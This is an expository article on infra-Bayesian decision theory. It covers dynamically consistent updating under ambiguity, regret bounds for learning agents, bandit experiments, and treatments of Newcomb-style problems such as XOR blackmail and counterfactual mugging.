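Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, use a version of this urn to show that the problem is not limited to one updating rule. Once the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, the possible payoffs from betting on red or black are the same whether yellow would have paid 1 or 0. An agent that considers only what can still happen must therefore choose the same colour in both cases. But Ellsberg's pattern is to choose red if yellow pays 0 and black if yellow pays 1, so any rule that ignores the excluded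 state must make the agent abandon one of these two plans.

This example illustrates a general result. Economists call an agent consequentialist if it considers only outcomes that are still possible, and say it satisfies reduction if it judges a plan only by its payoff in each state. Together with dynamic consistency and some standard assumptions, these two properties imply expected utility, so an agent that shows Ellsberg's pattern has to give up at least one of the three. Gul and Pesendorfer (2018), in *Evaluating Ambiguous Random Variables and Updating by Proxy*, keep consequentialism and evaluate plans by working backwards, but their agents may care about when uncertainty is resolved.

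### Older remedies

*Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Gilboa and Schmeidler 1991; journal version 1993) derives an agent's preferences after an observation from its earlier ones. As Pires explains, the method uses an act h to fix the payoffs in the states the observation excludes. After the observation, the agent prefers f to g if it previously preferred "f on the event, h elsewhere" to "g on the event, h elsewhere". The choice of h makes no difference for an expected-utility agent, but it can reverse a maxmin agent's preference.

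Gilboa and Schmeidler favour letting h be the best possible prize. The agent then behaves as though the observation were a disappointment, which fits the agent's pessimism. When a non-additive probability can also describe the agent's beliefs, as it can for this urn, the method is equivalent to maximum-likelihood updating, in which the agent keeps only the distributions that gave the observation its highest probability and conditions those. "Not yellow" is most probable at t = 2/3, which makes red worth 1/3 and black worth 2/3.

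The agent then bets on black, as it planned to do when yellow paid 1. But it also bets on black if yellow paid 0, though it had planned to bet on red in that case. If h is instead the worst prize, the agent bets on red in both cases. With a fixed h, the agent reliably follows its plan only if h matches what the plan would have earned in the excluded states.

In 2003, the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider instead restricted the credal set by requiring it to be rectangular. Hanany and Klibanoff call a set rectangular if it contains every distribution that combines the probability of the event from one member of the set, the conditional probabilities given the event from a second, and the conditional probabilities given its absence from a third. Conditioning every distribution is then dynamically consistent, provided that the agent's observations follow a sequence fixed in advance.

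The urn's set is not rectangular, because t determines both the probability of "not yellow" and the probability of red given "not yellow". To make it rectangular, the agent would have to let these two probabilities vary independently, each from 1/3 to 1. The probability of red could then be anything from 1/9 to 1, so the agent would lose the one thing it knew about the urn, that a third of the balls are red. It would value black-or-yellow at 0 and red-or-yellow at 1/3, so Ellsberg's pattern would disappear along with the inconsistency.

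Hanany and Klibanoff keep the original set and give up consequentialism. Their agent finds the distributions under which its plan is at least as good as any available alternative that pays the same in the excluded states. It conditions at least one of these on the observation, and may add others only if, once conditioned, they give the plan at least as high an expected utility. On the 90-ball urn with yellow paying 1, the plan is black, and the distributions that support it give black a probability t of at least 1/3. The largest set the rule allows gives black a conditional probability between 1/2 and 2/3, so the agent values black at 1/2 and red at 1/3. If yellow pays 0, the plan is red, and the distributions that support it have t of at most 1/3, so red is worth 1/2 and black 0.

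The revised set also has to depend on the options available. If a third option pays 0.6 when the ball is red or black, with yellow paying the same as before, the best plans are still red when yellow pays 0 and black when yellow pays 1. To stick with red, the agent needs a revised set in which every distribution gives red a probability of at least 0.6, and to stick with black it needs a set that does the same for black. No distribution belongs to both sets, so two agents with the same prior beliefs and the same observation must end up with different beliefs about the ball to stick with their plans, if yellow pays 0 for one and 1 for the other.

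### The infra-Bayesian update

Conditioning discards two pieces of information about each distribution: how probable it made the observation, and how much the agent stood to earn under it if the observation had been different. Kosoy and Appel keep both in an a-measure, written (m, b). The measure m gives each remaining state a non-negative weight, and the weights need not total 1. The non-negative number b records the expected payoff from outcomes the observation ruled out. An act's score under an a-measure is the sum of its payoffs weighted by m, plus b. The agent judges the act by its lowest score over the set.

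The update has three steps:

1. Cut each measure down to the states that remain, without rescaling it.
2. Calculate the expected payoff that the agent's plan would have earned in the excluded states, and add it to b.
3. Renormalise. Subtract one common amount from every b, then divide every m and b by one common factor, so that an act paying 0 in all the remaining states is worth 0 and an act paying 1 in all of them is worth 1.

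If yellow pays 1, the distribution (1/3, t, 2/3 − t) becomes an a-measure with weight 1/3 on red, weight t on black, and an added number of 2/3 − t. The extremes are t = 0, where black has weight 0 and the added number is 2/3, and t = 2/3, where black has weight 2/3 and the added number is 0. A bet on red scores 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 under the first and 1/3 under the second, so it is worth 1/3. A bet on black scores 2/3 under both, so it is worth 2/3. The agent therefore bets on black, as planned. Renormalising changes nothing because a sure payoff of 0 is already worth 0 and a sure payoff of 1 is already worth 1.

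If yellow pays 0, both added numbers are 0. A bet on red scores 1/3 at both extremes, while a bet on black scores 0 at one of them, so the agent bets on red. An act that pays 1 on both red and black has a lowest score of 1/3, so renormalising multiplies every score by 3.

| Rule | Yellow pays 0: red | Yellow pays 0: black | Yellow pays 1: red | Yellow pays 1: black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the plan beforehand | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
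| Conditioning every distribution | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Maximum likelihood | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Hanany and Klibanoff, largest set | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Infra-Bayesian | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

For the general formula, let g be the payoffs of the agent's plan in the excluded states, and write I(f, g) for the value, before the observation, of an act that pays f on the observed event and g elsewhere. Then:

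new value of f = [I(f, g) − I(0, g)] / [I(1, g) − I(0, g)]

Updating an a-measure (m, b) restricts m to the event and divides it by I(1, g) − I(0, g). It also adds to b the expected payoff of g on the excluded states under m, subtracts I(0, g), and divides the result by the same quantity.

Dynamic consistency follows because subtracting a constant and dividing by a positive number never changes an order. The agent therefore prefers f to another act after the observation exactly when it preferred the plan containing f to the plan containing the other act beforehand. If the set contains only one distribution, the contribution of g is the same in every term and cancels. This leaves Bayes' rule, so a Bayesian can ignore what it would have earned without the observation. With several distributions, the contribution of g doesn't cancel, because different choices of f can have different worst cases.

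The update handles dilation in the same way. Suppose the agent planned to bet on heads whatever the exclusive-or turned out to be, and the result is 0. Before renormalising, the a-measure for each q gives heads a weight of q/2, and its added number is (1 − q)/2, the expected winnings had the result been 1. The bet on heads scores 1/2 for every q. A sure payoff of 0.4 scores 0.2 + (1 − q)/2, which falls to 0.2 at q = 1. The agent keeps its bet because the winnings it expected after the other result still act as a hedge.

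The formula fails if I(1, g) = I(0, g). In that case nothing the agent does after the observation can raise its worst-case value. Kosoy and Appel compare this to conditioning an ordinary distribution on an event of probability 0.

If the agent has a weighted mixture of hypotheses, it updates each hypothesis separately and multiplies that hypothesis's weight by its value of I(1, g) − I(0, g). For example, an agent might give equal weight to "every even-numbered bit is 0" and "all the bits are fair coin flips", then observe that bit 2 is 0. If g is constant, the multipliers are 1 and 1/2, as in Bayes' rule, so the normalized weights are 2/3 and 1/3. The value of a bet that bit 4 is 0 rises from 3/4 to 5/6.

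The multiplier is not always a probability. Kosoy and Appel interpret it as a measure of how much is at stake for the agent after the observation. For example, the hypothesis "every other bit is 0" leaves bit 1 unconstrained. Suppose the agent sees that bit 1 is 0. If it would have earned 0 had bit 1 been 1, the multiplier is 0 and the hypothesis drops out, though the observation is no evidence against it. If it would have earned 1, the multiplier is 1 and the hypothesis gains weight. For an agent that doesn't care what happens in cases where the observation is different, Appel later recommended setting g to 1, since the distributions that made the observation most probable then tend to determine the agent's choice. Gilboa and Schmeidler's best-prize rule has the same effect.

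### What the functional loses

An infradistribution is a closed, convex, normalised set of a-measures that includes every a-measure that can never lower the minimum. In a crisp infradistribution, the a-measures that determine the minimum all have a total weight of 1 and an added number of 0. Updating a crisp infradistribution can produce one that is not crisp, and the agent's valuations then lose two of the properties that Gilboa and Schmeidler proved for maxmin.

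Suppose yellow pays 1/2. After the observation "not yellow", the extreme points of the set are (1/3 red, 0 black; 1/3) and (1/3 red, 2/3 black; 0), where the number after the semicolon is the expected payoff from yellow. An act that pays r on red and s on black is then worth r/3 plus the smaller of 1/3 and 2s/3. Renormalising multiplies this value by 3/2, giving r/2 plus the smaller of 1/2 and s.

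Positive homogeneity fails, because a bet that pays 1/2 on black and a bet that pays 1 on black are both worth 1/2. Once black pays more than yellow would have, the worst case is an urn with no black balls, so raising the prize on black doesn't raise the bet's value. Additivity in constants fails too, because a sure payoff of 1/2 is worth 3/4. The updated value measures how far the whole plan's value lies between its minimum and maximum. With yellow paying 1/2, these are 0 and 2/3, and a plan that pays 1/2 on every colour is worth 1/2, which is three quarters of the way up.

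The agent's valuation of acts remains monotone and concave. Concavity means that a mixture of two acts is worth at least the corresponding average of their values, so the agent can still value hedging. Kosoy and Appel prove a duality in which infradistributions correspond one-to-one with the monotone, concave and suitably continuous functionals on acts with payoffs between 0 and 1 that assign a sure payoff of 0 the value 0 and a sure payoff of 1 the value 1.

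The duality extends the geometric argument for maxmin. At any act, a flat surface can touch the graph of a concave functional from above. For maxmin, homogeneity lets this surface pass through the origin, so it represents an expectation with no constant added. Without homogeneity, the surface may cross the vertical axis at a positive height. Its slopes give the measure m, and the height at which it crosses the axis gives the number b.

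Giving up the two properties lets the infra-Bayesian update avoid an impossibility result. Hanany and Klibanoff require only that the planned act remain optimal. They show that if the revised preferences must be maxmin over ordinary distributions, no rule can also preserve the agent's ranking of all the available acts that pay the same as the plan in the excluded states. The infra-Bayesian update preserves this ranking, but the resulting preferences need not be maxmin over any credal set. For example, when yellow pays 1/2, the agent is indifferent between prizes of 1/2 and 1 on black but prefers either to nothing. Maxmin cannot produce these preferences, because indifference between the two prizes would mean that black had a lowest probability of 0, which would make both bets worthless.

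### Who found the rule

In their 2020 posts, Kosoy and Appel wrote that they had arrived at the idea independently and only later learned of imprecise probability. They named two main innovations that they had not found elsewhere. The first was adding extra data to sets of distributions to make updates dynamically consistent. The second was the treatment of environments and the link to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the rewards its actions bring.

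Kosoy later wrote that the correct update rule was already in Gilboa and Schmeidler's 1993 paper. The paper expressed beliefs as orderings of actions, without a-measures or nonlinear functionals, but she called the result equivalent. She still claimed some advantages for the infra-Bayesian formulation, and said that the main novelty was combining imprecise probability with reinforcement learning theory.

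Her correction fits the formula, because g plays the role of Gilboa and Schmeidler's h, but their preferred h, the best prize, does not always keep the agent to its original plan. Hanany and Klibanoff describe a 1992 rule by Mark Machina and David Schmeidler that fills the excluded states with the payoffs of the act the agent originally chose. This choice of g gives infra-Bayesianism its dynamic consistency.

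### Should an old plan bind the agent?

An agent that updates in this way lets its choice depend on winnings it can no longer receive. One reader of the 2020 posts objected to this, using a variant of the posts' own example. The agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and says "heads" or "tails", without knowing which of two environments it is in. In the first, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, it earns 0.5 if the coin landed tails, whatever it says; if the coin landed heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0.1 for saying "heads".

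Always saying "tails" earns an expected 0.5 in one environment and 0.75 in the other, while naming the side that came up earns 1 and 0.3. The maxmin policy is therefore always to say "tails", since its worst case is 0.5 rather than 0.3. But once the coin has landed heads, saying "heads" earns 1 or 0.1 and saying "tails" earns 0 or 1, so "heads" has the better worst case. The reader asked why the agent should still follow the policy it chose before the flip.

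Kosoy replied that one could also ask of Bayes' rule why today's beliefs should be tied to yesterday's, since a prior is subjective. She answered by considering an agent that can make its successors act optimally from its own point of view. Such an agent needs dynamic consistency, which Bayes' rule provides for one distribution and the new update provides for a set of them. She added that the guarantees sought for a learning algorithm are defined from the standpoint of the prior, so an algorithm designed to meet them should stay consistent with that standpoint.

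The comparison with Bayes' rule only partly supports the argument. A Bayesian can follow its plan while ignoring the excluded states, but a maxmin agent has to choose between the two, and consequentialism supports the reader's preference for "heads". Kosoy's point about guarantees is stronger. A guarantee of at least 0.5, made before the toss, holds only if the agent also says "tails" after heads. A designer who wants that guarantee to hold has a reason to bind the agent, but someone who first meets the problem after the coin has landed may not.

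Kosoy also allows an exception to the usual rule. An agent may have reason to trust its later self's reasoning more than its current reasoning, for example because the later self will have had more time to compute. The agent's beliefs about the outside world may then change in ways the rule doesn't allow, unless it treats the results of its computations as observations too.

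## Learning from experience and facing predictors

An agent that acts many times can gather evidence, and its actions affect what it later sees. Reinforcement learning theory describes this with environments and policies. An environment gives the probability of each possible next observation after any history of actions and observations. A policy gives the agent's action after any history. Together, they determine one probability distribution over histories.

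An infra-Bayesian hypothesis starts from a set of environments. It maps each policy to a credal set of distributions over histories, formed by pairing the policy with each environment and then adding averages and limits of the resulting distributions. A policy's value under the hypothesis is the lower expectation of its total payoff. The highest value that any policy can reach is the hypothesis's guarantee, and a policy's regret is the amount by which its value falls short of that guarantee.

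An agent that turns down a bet offered once may accept it when it is offered many times. The agent in the earlier example gave weight 0.4 to "the next bit is 1 with probability at least 0.6" and 0.6 to total ignorance, so it turned down a bet that cost 0.3 and paid 1 if the bit was 1. Suppose it can now make this bet 1,000 times, and the first hypothesis applies to every bit. It could keep betting but stop before its net losses exceed 3. Under total ignorance, this policy loses at most 3. Under the first hypothesis, its minimum expected gain is nearly 300, because the chance of losing enough to stop early is below one in a thousand. The policy is worth about 0.4 × 300 − 0.6 × 3, or 118, so the agent prefers it to never betting, which is worth 0.

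### What the agent can learn

Suppose an agent guesses heads or tails before each coin toss and earns 1 point for a correct guess. The same coin is used throughout, but its bias is unknown, and each possible bias is a separate hypothesis. The agent can guess whichever side has come up more often, breaking ties at random. If the coin lands heads 80% of the time, the best policy for that hypothesis is to always guess heads. The agent's expected total never falls more than 5/6 of a point behind that policy's, however long the game lasts, because tails is rarely ahead after many tosses.

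If the bias can be different at each toss, past results carry no information about the next one. Any deterministic policy has a guaranteed value of 0, because some sequence of biases makes every guess wrong. Guessing at random guarantees 1/2 a toss if nothing in the environment can predict the guess, but the agent can't improve on that by using earlier results. It can still learn the range in which the bias varies. If the bias is always at least 0.6, guessing heads guarantees 0.6 a toss, and an agent unsure whether the bias stays above 0.6 or below 0.4 can soon find out.

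A class of hypotheses is learnable if some family of policies has average regret that approaches 0 on every hypothesis in the class as the agent gives more weight to the distant future. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, a 2025 series of posts by the mathematician Brittany Gelb, sets out a general result about countable, learnable classes. If the agent's prior gives every hypothesis in such a class a positive weight, then any family of policies that maximises the weighted average of the lower expectations learns the whole class.

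The proof has two steps. Since the class is learnable, some family of policies has a weighted average regret that approaches 0, and the maximising family's average is no higher. Regret is never negative, so the regret on one hypothesis is at most the weighted average divided by that hypothesis's weight. If the average is 0.001 and the hypothesis has weight 0.01, its regret is at most 0.1.

Some hypothesis classes are not learnable. Suppose the agent must choose between two doors that lock behind it, one leading to a payoff of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever. If one hypothesis places the payoff of 1 behind the first door and another places it behind the second, no policy has low regret on both. The theorem gives no rate of learning, but it doesn't require an exact description of the true environment. If that environment belongs to the set of at least one hypothesis in the class, the agent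 eventually earns about as much as that hypothesis guarantees, and possibly more.

### Robust Markov decision processes

Worst-case planning over many steps is older than infra-Bayesianism. In a Markov decision process, the current state and the agent's action determine the probabilities of the next state. In 2005, Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, published methods for robust versions, in which each combination of state and action has a set of possible distributions over the next state.

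For example, suppose a tiger population survives the year with probability 0.94 if a conservation group manages it, and between 0.8 and 0.92 if the group does nothing. The worst case for doing nothing is 0.8, so management is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.14 of the value of survival. To plan for several years, the group starts with the last year and works backwards, using the worst distribution at each step. This works because the distribution in one year doesn't restrict the distribution in the next. Epstein and Schneider required this condition, which is called rectangularity.

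The planner in this example knows the sets in advance. Later research added learning, but Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that most of it also assumes that each set is a ball around a central distribution and that the training data come from the centres. These assumptions suit a robot that trains in an accurate simulator before it enters a real building. An infra-Bayesian agent has to learn from the real environment which sets apply, and the distributions there may change in response to its earlier actions.

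### How fast the agent learns

The simplest setting for measuring the speed of learning is a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options called arms and sees the outcome. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives each arm a fixed but unknown credal set of distributions over outcomes. An adversary picks a distribution from the set and may pick a different one each round. The paper measures regret against the value of this game, which is the highest lower expectation of any arm.

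Kosoy assumes that the hypotheses belong to a space of dimension Z. For each arm, a hypothesis states W linear equations, and the arm's credal set contains every distribution that satisfies them. Her algorithm builds on a standard method that chooses the arm with the highest optimistic estimate. If the estimate is right, the agent does well, and if it is wrong, the result corrects it. Over T rounds, the regret is at most of the order of

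Z² (1/s + 1) R √(WT)

apart from logarithmic factors. R measures how sensitive the problem is to small errors, and s reflects the angle at which the solutions of the equations meet the boundary of the set of all distributions. The numbers of arms and outcomes do not appear directly, so the bound can be useful even when both are large. The square root means that 100 times as many rounds multiply the bound on total regret by ten, so the bound on average regret falls to a tenth. No algorithm can improve on √T in general, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case and already require it.

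Appel and Kosoy reduce Z² to Z and extend the theory to a much wider range of problems. In their framework, the agent knows how actions and observations determine its reward, which lies between 0 and 1. Each hypothesis maps each action to a credal set over observations. An "action" can be a whole policy for an episode, so the framework includes robust Markov decision processes that restart after a fixed number of steps.

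Their algorithm forecasts outcomes with a simulated prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor that profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts stray from it. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant. No bettor can therefore profit indefinitely, so the forecasts must come close to any true hypothesis. In *New Paper Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory*, Kosoy compares the algorithm to Garrabrant induction, an earlier market-based method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements.

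The market also needs a pessimistic bettor, which profits when reward forecasts are too high. Suppose a true hypothesis guarantees that an arm's expected reward is at least 0.7, the actual expected reward is 0.8, and the market keeps predicting 0.9. The forecast is consistent with the hypothesis but still misleads the agent.

For robust Markov decision processes with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, the regret over T episodes is at most on the order of H√(S³AT), again ignoring logarithms. This bound requires the total expected reward in an episode to be at most 1 in at least one environment that the hypothesis allows. The best earlier bound, from research on two-player games, grew as T to the power 2/3. The new bound grows more slowly with T but depends more heavily on the number of states. If rewards are on the same scale and we ignore constants and logarithms, the new bound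 is lower only when T exceeds S⁷A, which is 40 million episodes for ten states and four actions.

Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is also not computationally efficient, and their paper leaves open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a √T rate in this setting. Their general upper and lower bounds on regret don't match. But if the agent can estimate the hypotheses well enough, the bounds are close enough to separate the problems where regret grows more slowly than T raised to some power below 1 from those where it does not.

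### A working agent

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small infra-Bayesian agent that updates a-measures and chooses by maxmin. When they first gave it a single a-measure and the same prior as a Bayesian agent, the two agents behaved identically on four ordinary bandit problems, as the theory requires.

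In the next experiment, the first arm gave a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second did so with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities could change at every step. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed an average reward of 0.4. It would never switch, even if the first arm had given higher rewards for a long time, because its only hypothesis allowed the probabilities to change at the next step.

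Aryal and colleagues measured regret against the better arm rather than the guaranteed 0.4. The infra-Bayesian agent loses at most 0.3 per step, when the arms pay 0.7 and 0.4. An agent that always chooses the first arm can lose 0.5, when they pay 0.3 and 0.8. Each Bayesian agent in the comparison was certain of one extreme pair of probabilities, and some of these priors favour the first arm. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform prior would have favoured the second. The experiment shows that a Bayesian's choice depends on its prior, but not that a Bayesian with a sensible prior does worse than the infra-Bayesian agent.

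In the last experiment, which involved more learning, one arm paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent didn't know which was which. In a risky world, the better-paying arm could also cost the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which arm paid more, but none to whether the world was risky. The greedy Bayesian agents, which always chose the arm with the higher expected payoff, had a prior for both.

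| Chance that the world is risky | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, 99% prior on risky | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, 1% prior on risky | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, 1% prior on risky | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |

The regrets in the risky world are multiples of 9.6, the expected loss from pulling the trapped arm once if the catastrophe has a probability of 1%. The Bayesian with the wrong prior typically pulls that arm dozens of times, because only a catastrophe gives it strong evidence of the trap. In a safe world, choosing the worse arm loses 0.4 per pull. The infra-Bayesian agent's regret of 39.6 therefore corresponds to 99 pulls of the worse arm, which it chose after discovering that the other arm gave more reward.

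The comparison again depends on the choice of priors. The higher-reward arm gains 0.4 per pull in a safe world and loses 9.6 in a risky one, so a greedy Bayesian that knows which arm is which avoids that arm whenever it puts the chance of a risky world above 4%. A Bayesian with an even prior would therefore be as cautious as the infra-Bayesian agent. The infra-Bayesian agent has a large advantage in the table because it is compared with an agent that was 99% sure the world was safe when the chance of a safe world was really 1%.

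### Newcomb's problem

Unlike the environments discussed so far, the one in Newcomb's problem responds to what the agent would do as well as to what it does. The agent may take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Causal decision theory, which considers only what an action causes, recommends taking both boxes because their contents are already fixed. Evidential decision theory treats the action as evidence about the contents and recommends taking only the opaque box.

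Kosoy and Appel encode a perfect predictor as a set of ordinary environments, one for each policy it might have predicted. In each environment, the contents of the opaque box depend only on that prediction. If the agent ever acts against the prediction, it receives a very high reward. The table gives the payoffs when the transparent box contains 1 and the opaque box contains 10 or 0.

| Agent's choice | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes | Lowest payoff |
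|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 10 | misprediction reward | 10 |
| Both boxes | misprediction reward | 1 | 1 |

The agent therefore takes one box. Without the misprediction reward, taking one box would yield 10 or 0 and taking both would yield 11 or 1, so a maxmin agent would take both. The reward prevents this by ensuring that the worst environment for the agent's policy is never one where the predictor is wrong.

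Instead of using this reward, which can look like a trick, Gelb's *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* treats a misprediction as a logical contradiction. The probability of that branch disappears, so the remaining probabilities may total less than 1. She scores outcomes by losses between 0 and 1, and the missing probability adds no loss, so it has the same effect as the best possible outcome. An agent that has this hypothesis and faces the problem repeatedly must settle on taking one box to keep its regret low.

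The same method handles problems where the standard theories fail. In XOR blackmail, a house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cause $1 million in damage. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites, and can predict what the owner will do, sends a letter demanding $1,000 if and only if exactly one of these is true: there are termites, or the owner will pay. An owner who pays gets the letter when there are no termites and loses $10,990 on average, compared with $10,000 for an owner who refuses. Evidential decision theory recommends paying, because payment is evidence that there are no termites. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* shows that the infra-Bayesian agent refuses.

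In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying earns $4,950 on average. The infra-Bayesian agent pays, while both standard theories refuse once the coin has landed heads.

Aryal and colleagues also tested their agent on Newcomb's problem, with payoffs of 10 and 1 and a predictor that is right with probability α. Taking one box has an expected payoff of 10α, and taking both has an expected payoff of 10(1 − α) + 1. One box is better when α is above 0.55, and the agent chose accordingly. But this didn't test the misprediction reward, because they gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. It could calculate each policy's expected payoff directly and had nothing to learn.

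Letting the credal set depend on the policy departs from Gilboa and Schmeidler's model, in which the agent uses the same set C for every act. One can recover a fixed set by treating whole environments as the states of the world and policies as the acts. The misprediction reward fits this description because the set of environments is the same for every policy. However, the payoffs then have to include a prize that the real predictor never offers.

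### Predictions that the agent cannot prove wrong

The encoding works only if an agent that would deviate from the prediction has some chance to do so. In one version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone when the agent sees it full. The best policy is to take only the full box, since the agent then always finds $1 million in it.

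Suppose the agent has this policy in the environment where the predictor expected it to take both boxes, so the second box is empty. The agent never sees a full box, so it never acts against the prediction and never earns the misprediction reward. The worst case for this policy is therefore an empty box, as it is for a policy of taking both. The agent expects to find the second box empty and is indifferent about what it would do if the box were full.

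Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, has the same structure. A driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and offers a lift only if the driver expects the traveller to pay on reaching town. If the driver wrongly expects the traveller not to pay, the traveller stays in the desert and never gets the chance to prove the driver wrong.

Gelb calls the missing condition pseudocausality. It fails if an optimal policy and a worse one differ only in situations that never arise under the worse policy. She proves that when the condition holds, a policy optimal for the encoded problem in the long run is also optimal for the original one. Kosoy and Appel also developed a version with an infinite misprediction reward that covers problems where the condition fails, but its mathematics is less elegant.

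Another solution is to add noise. Suppose the predictor fills the second box with probability 0.01 even when it expects the agent to take both. An agent that would take only the full box then has a small chance of contradicting that prediction each round. After 500 rounds, the chance that it has never done so is below 1%, so the environment where the predictor is always wrong is no longer the worst case. Over enough rounds, taking only the full box becomes optimal. In a single round, however, the two policies still tie, so a driver's occasional mistakes don't help a hitchhiker who needs only one lift.
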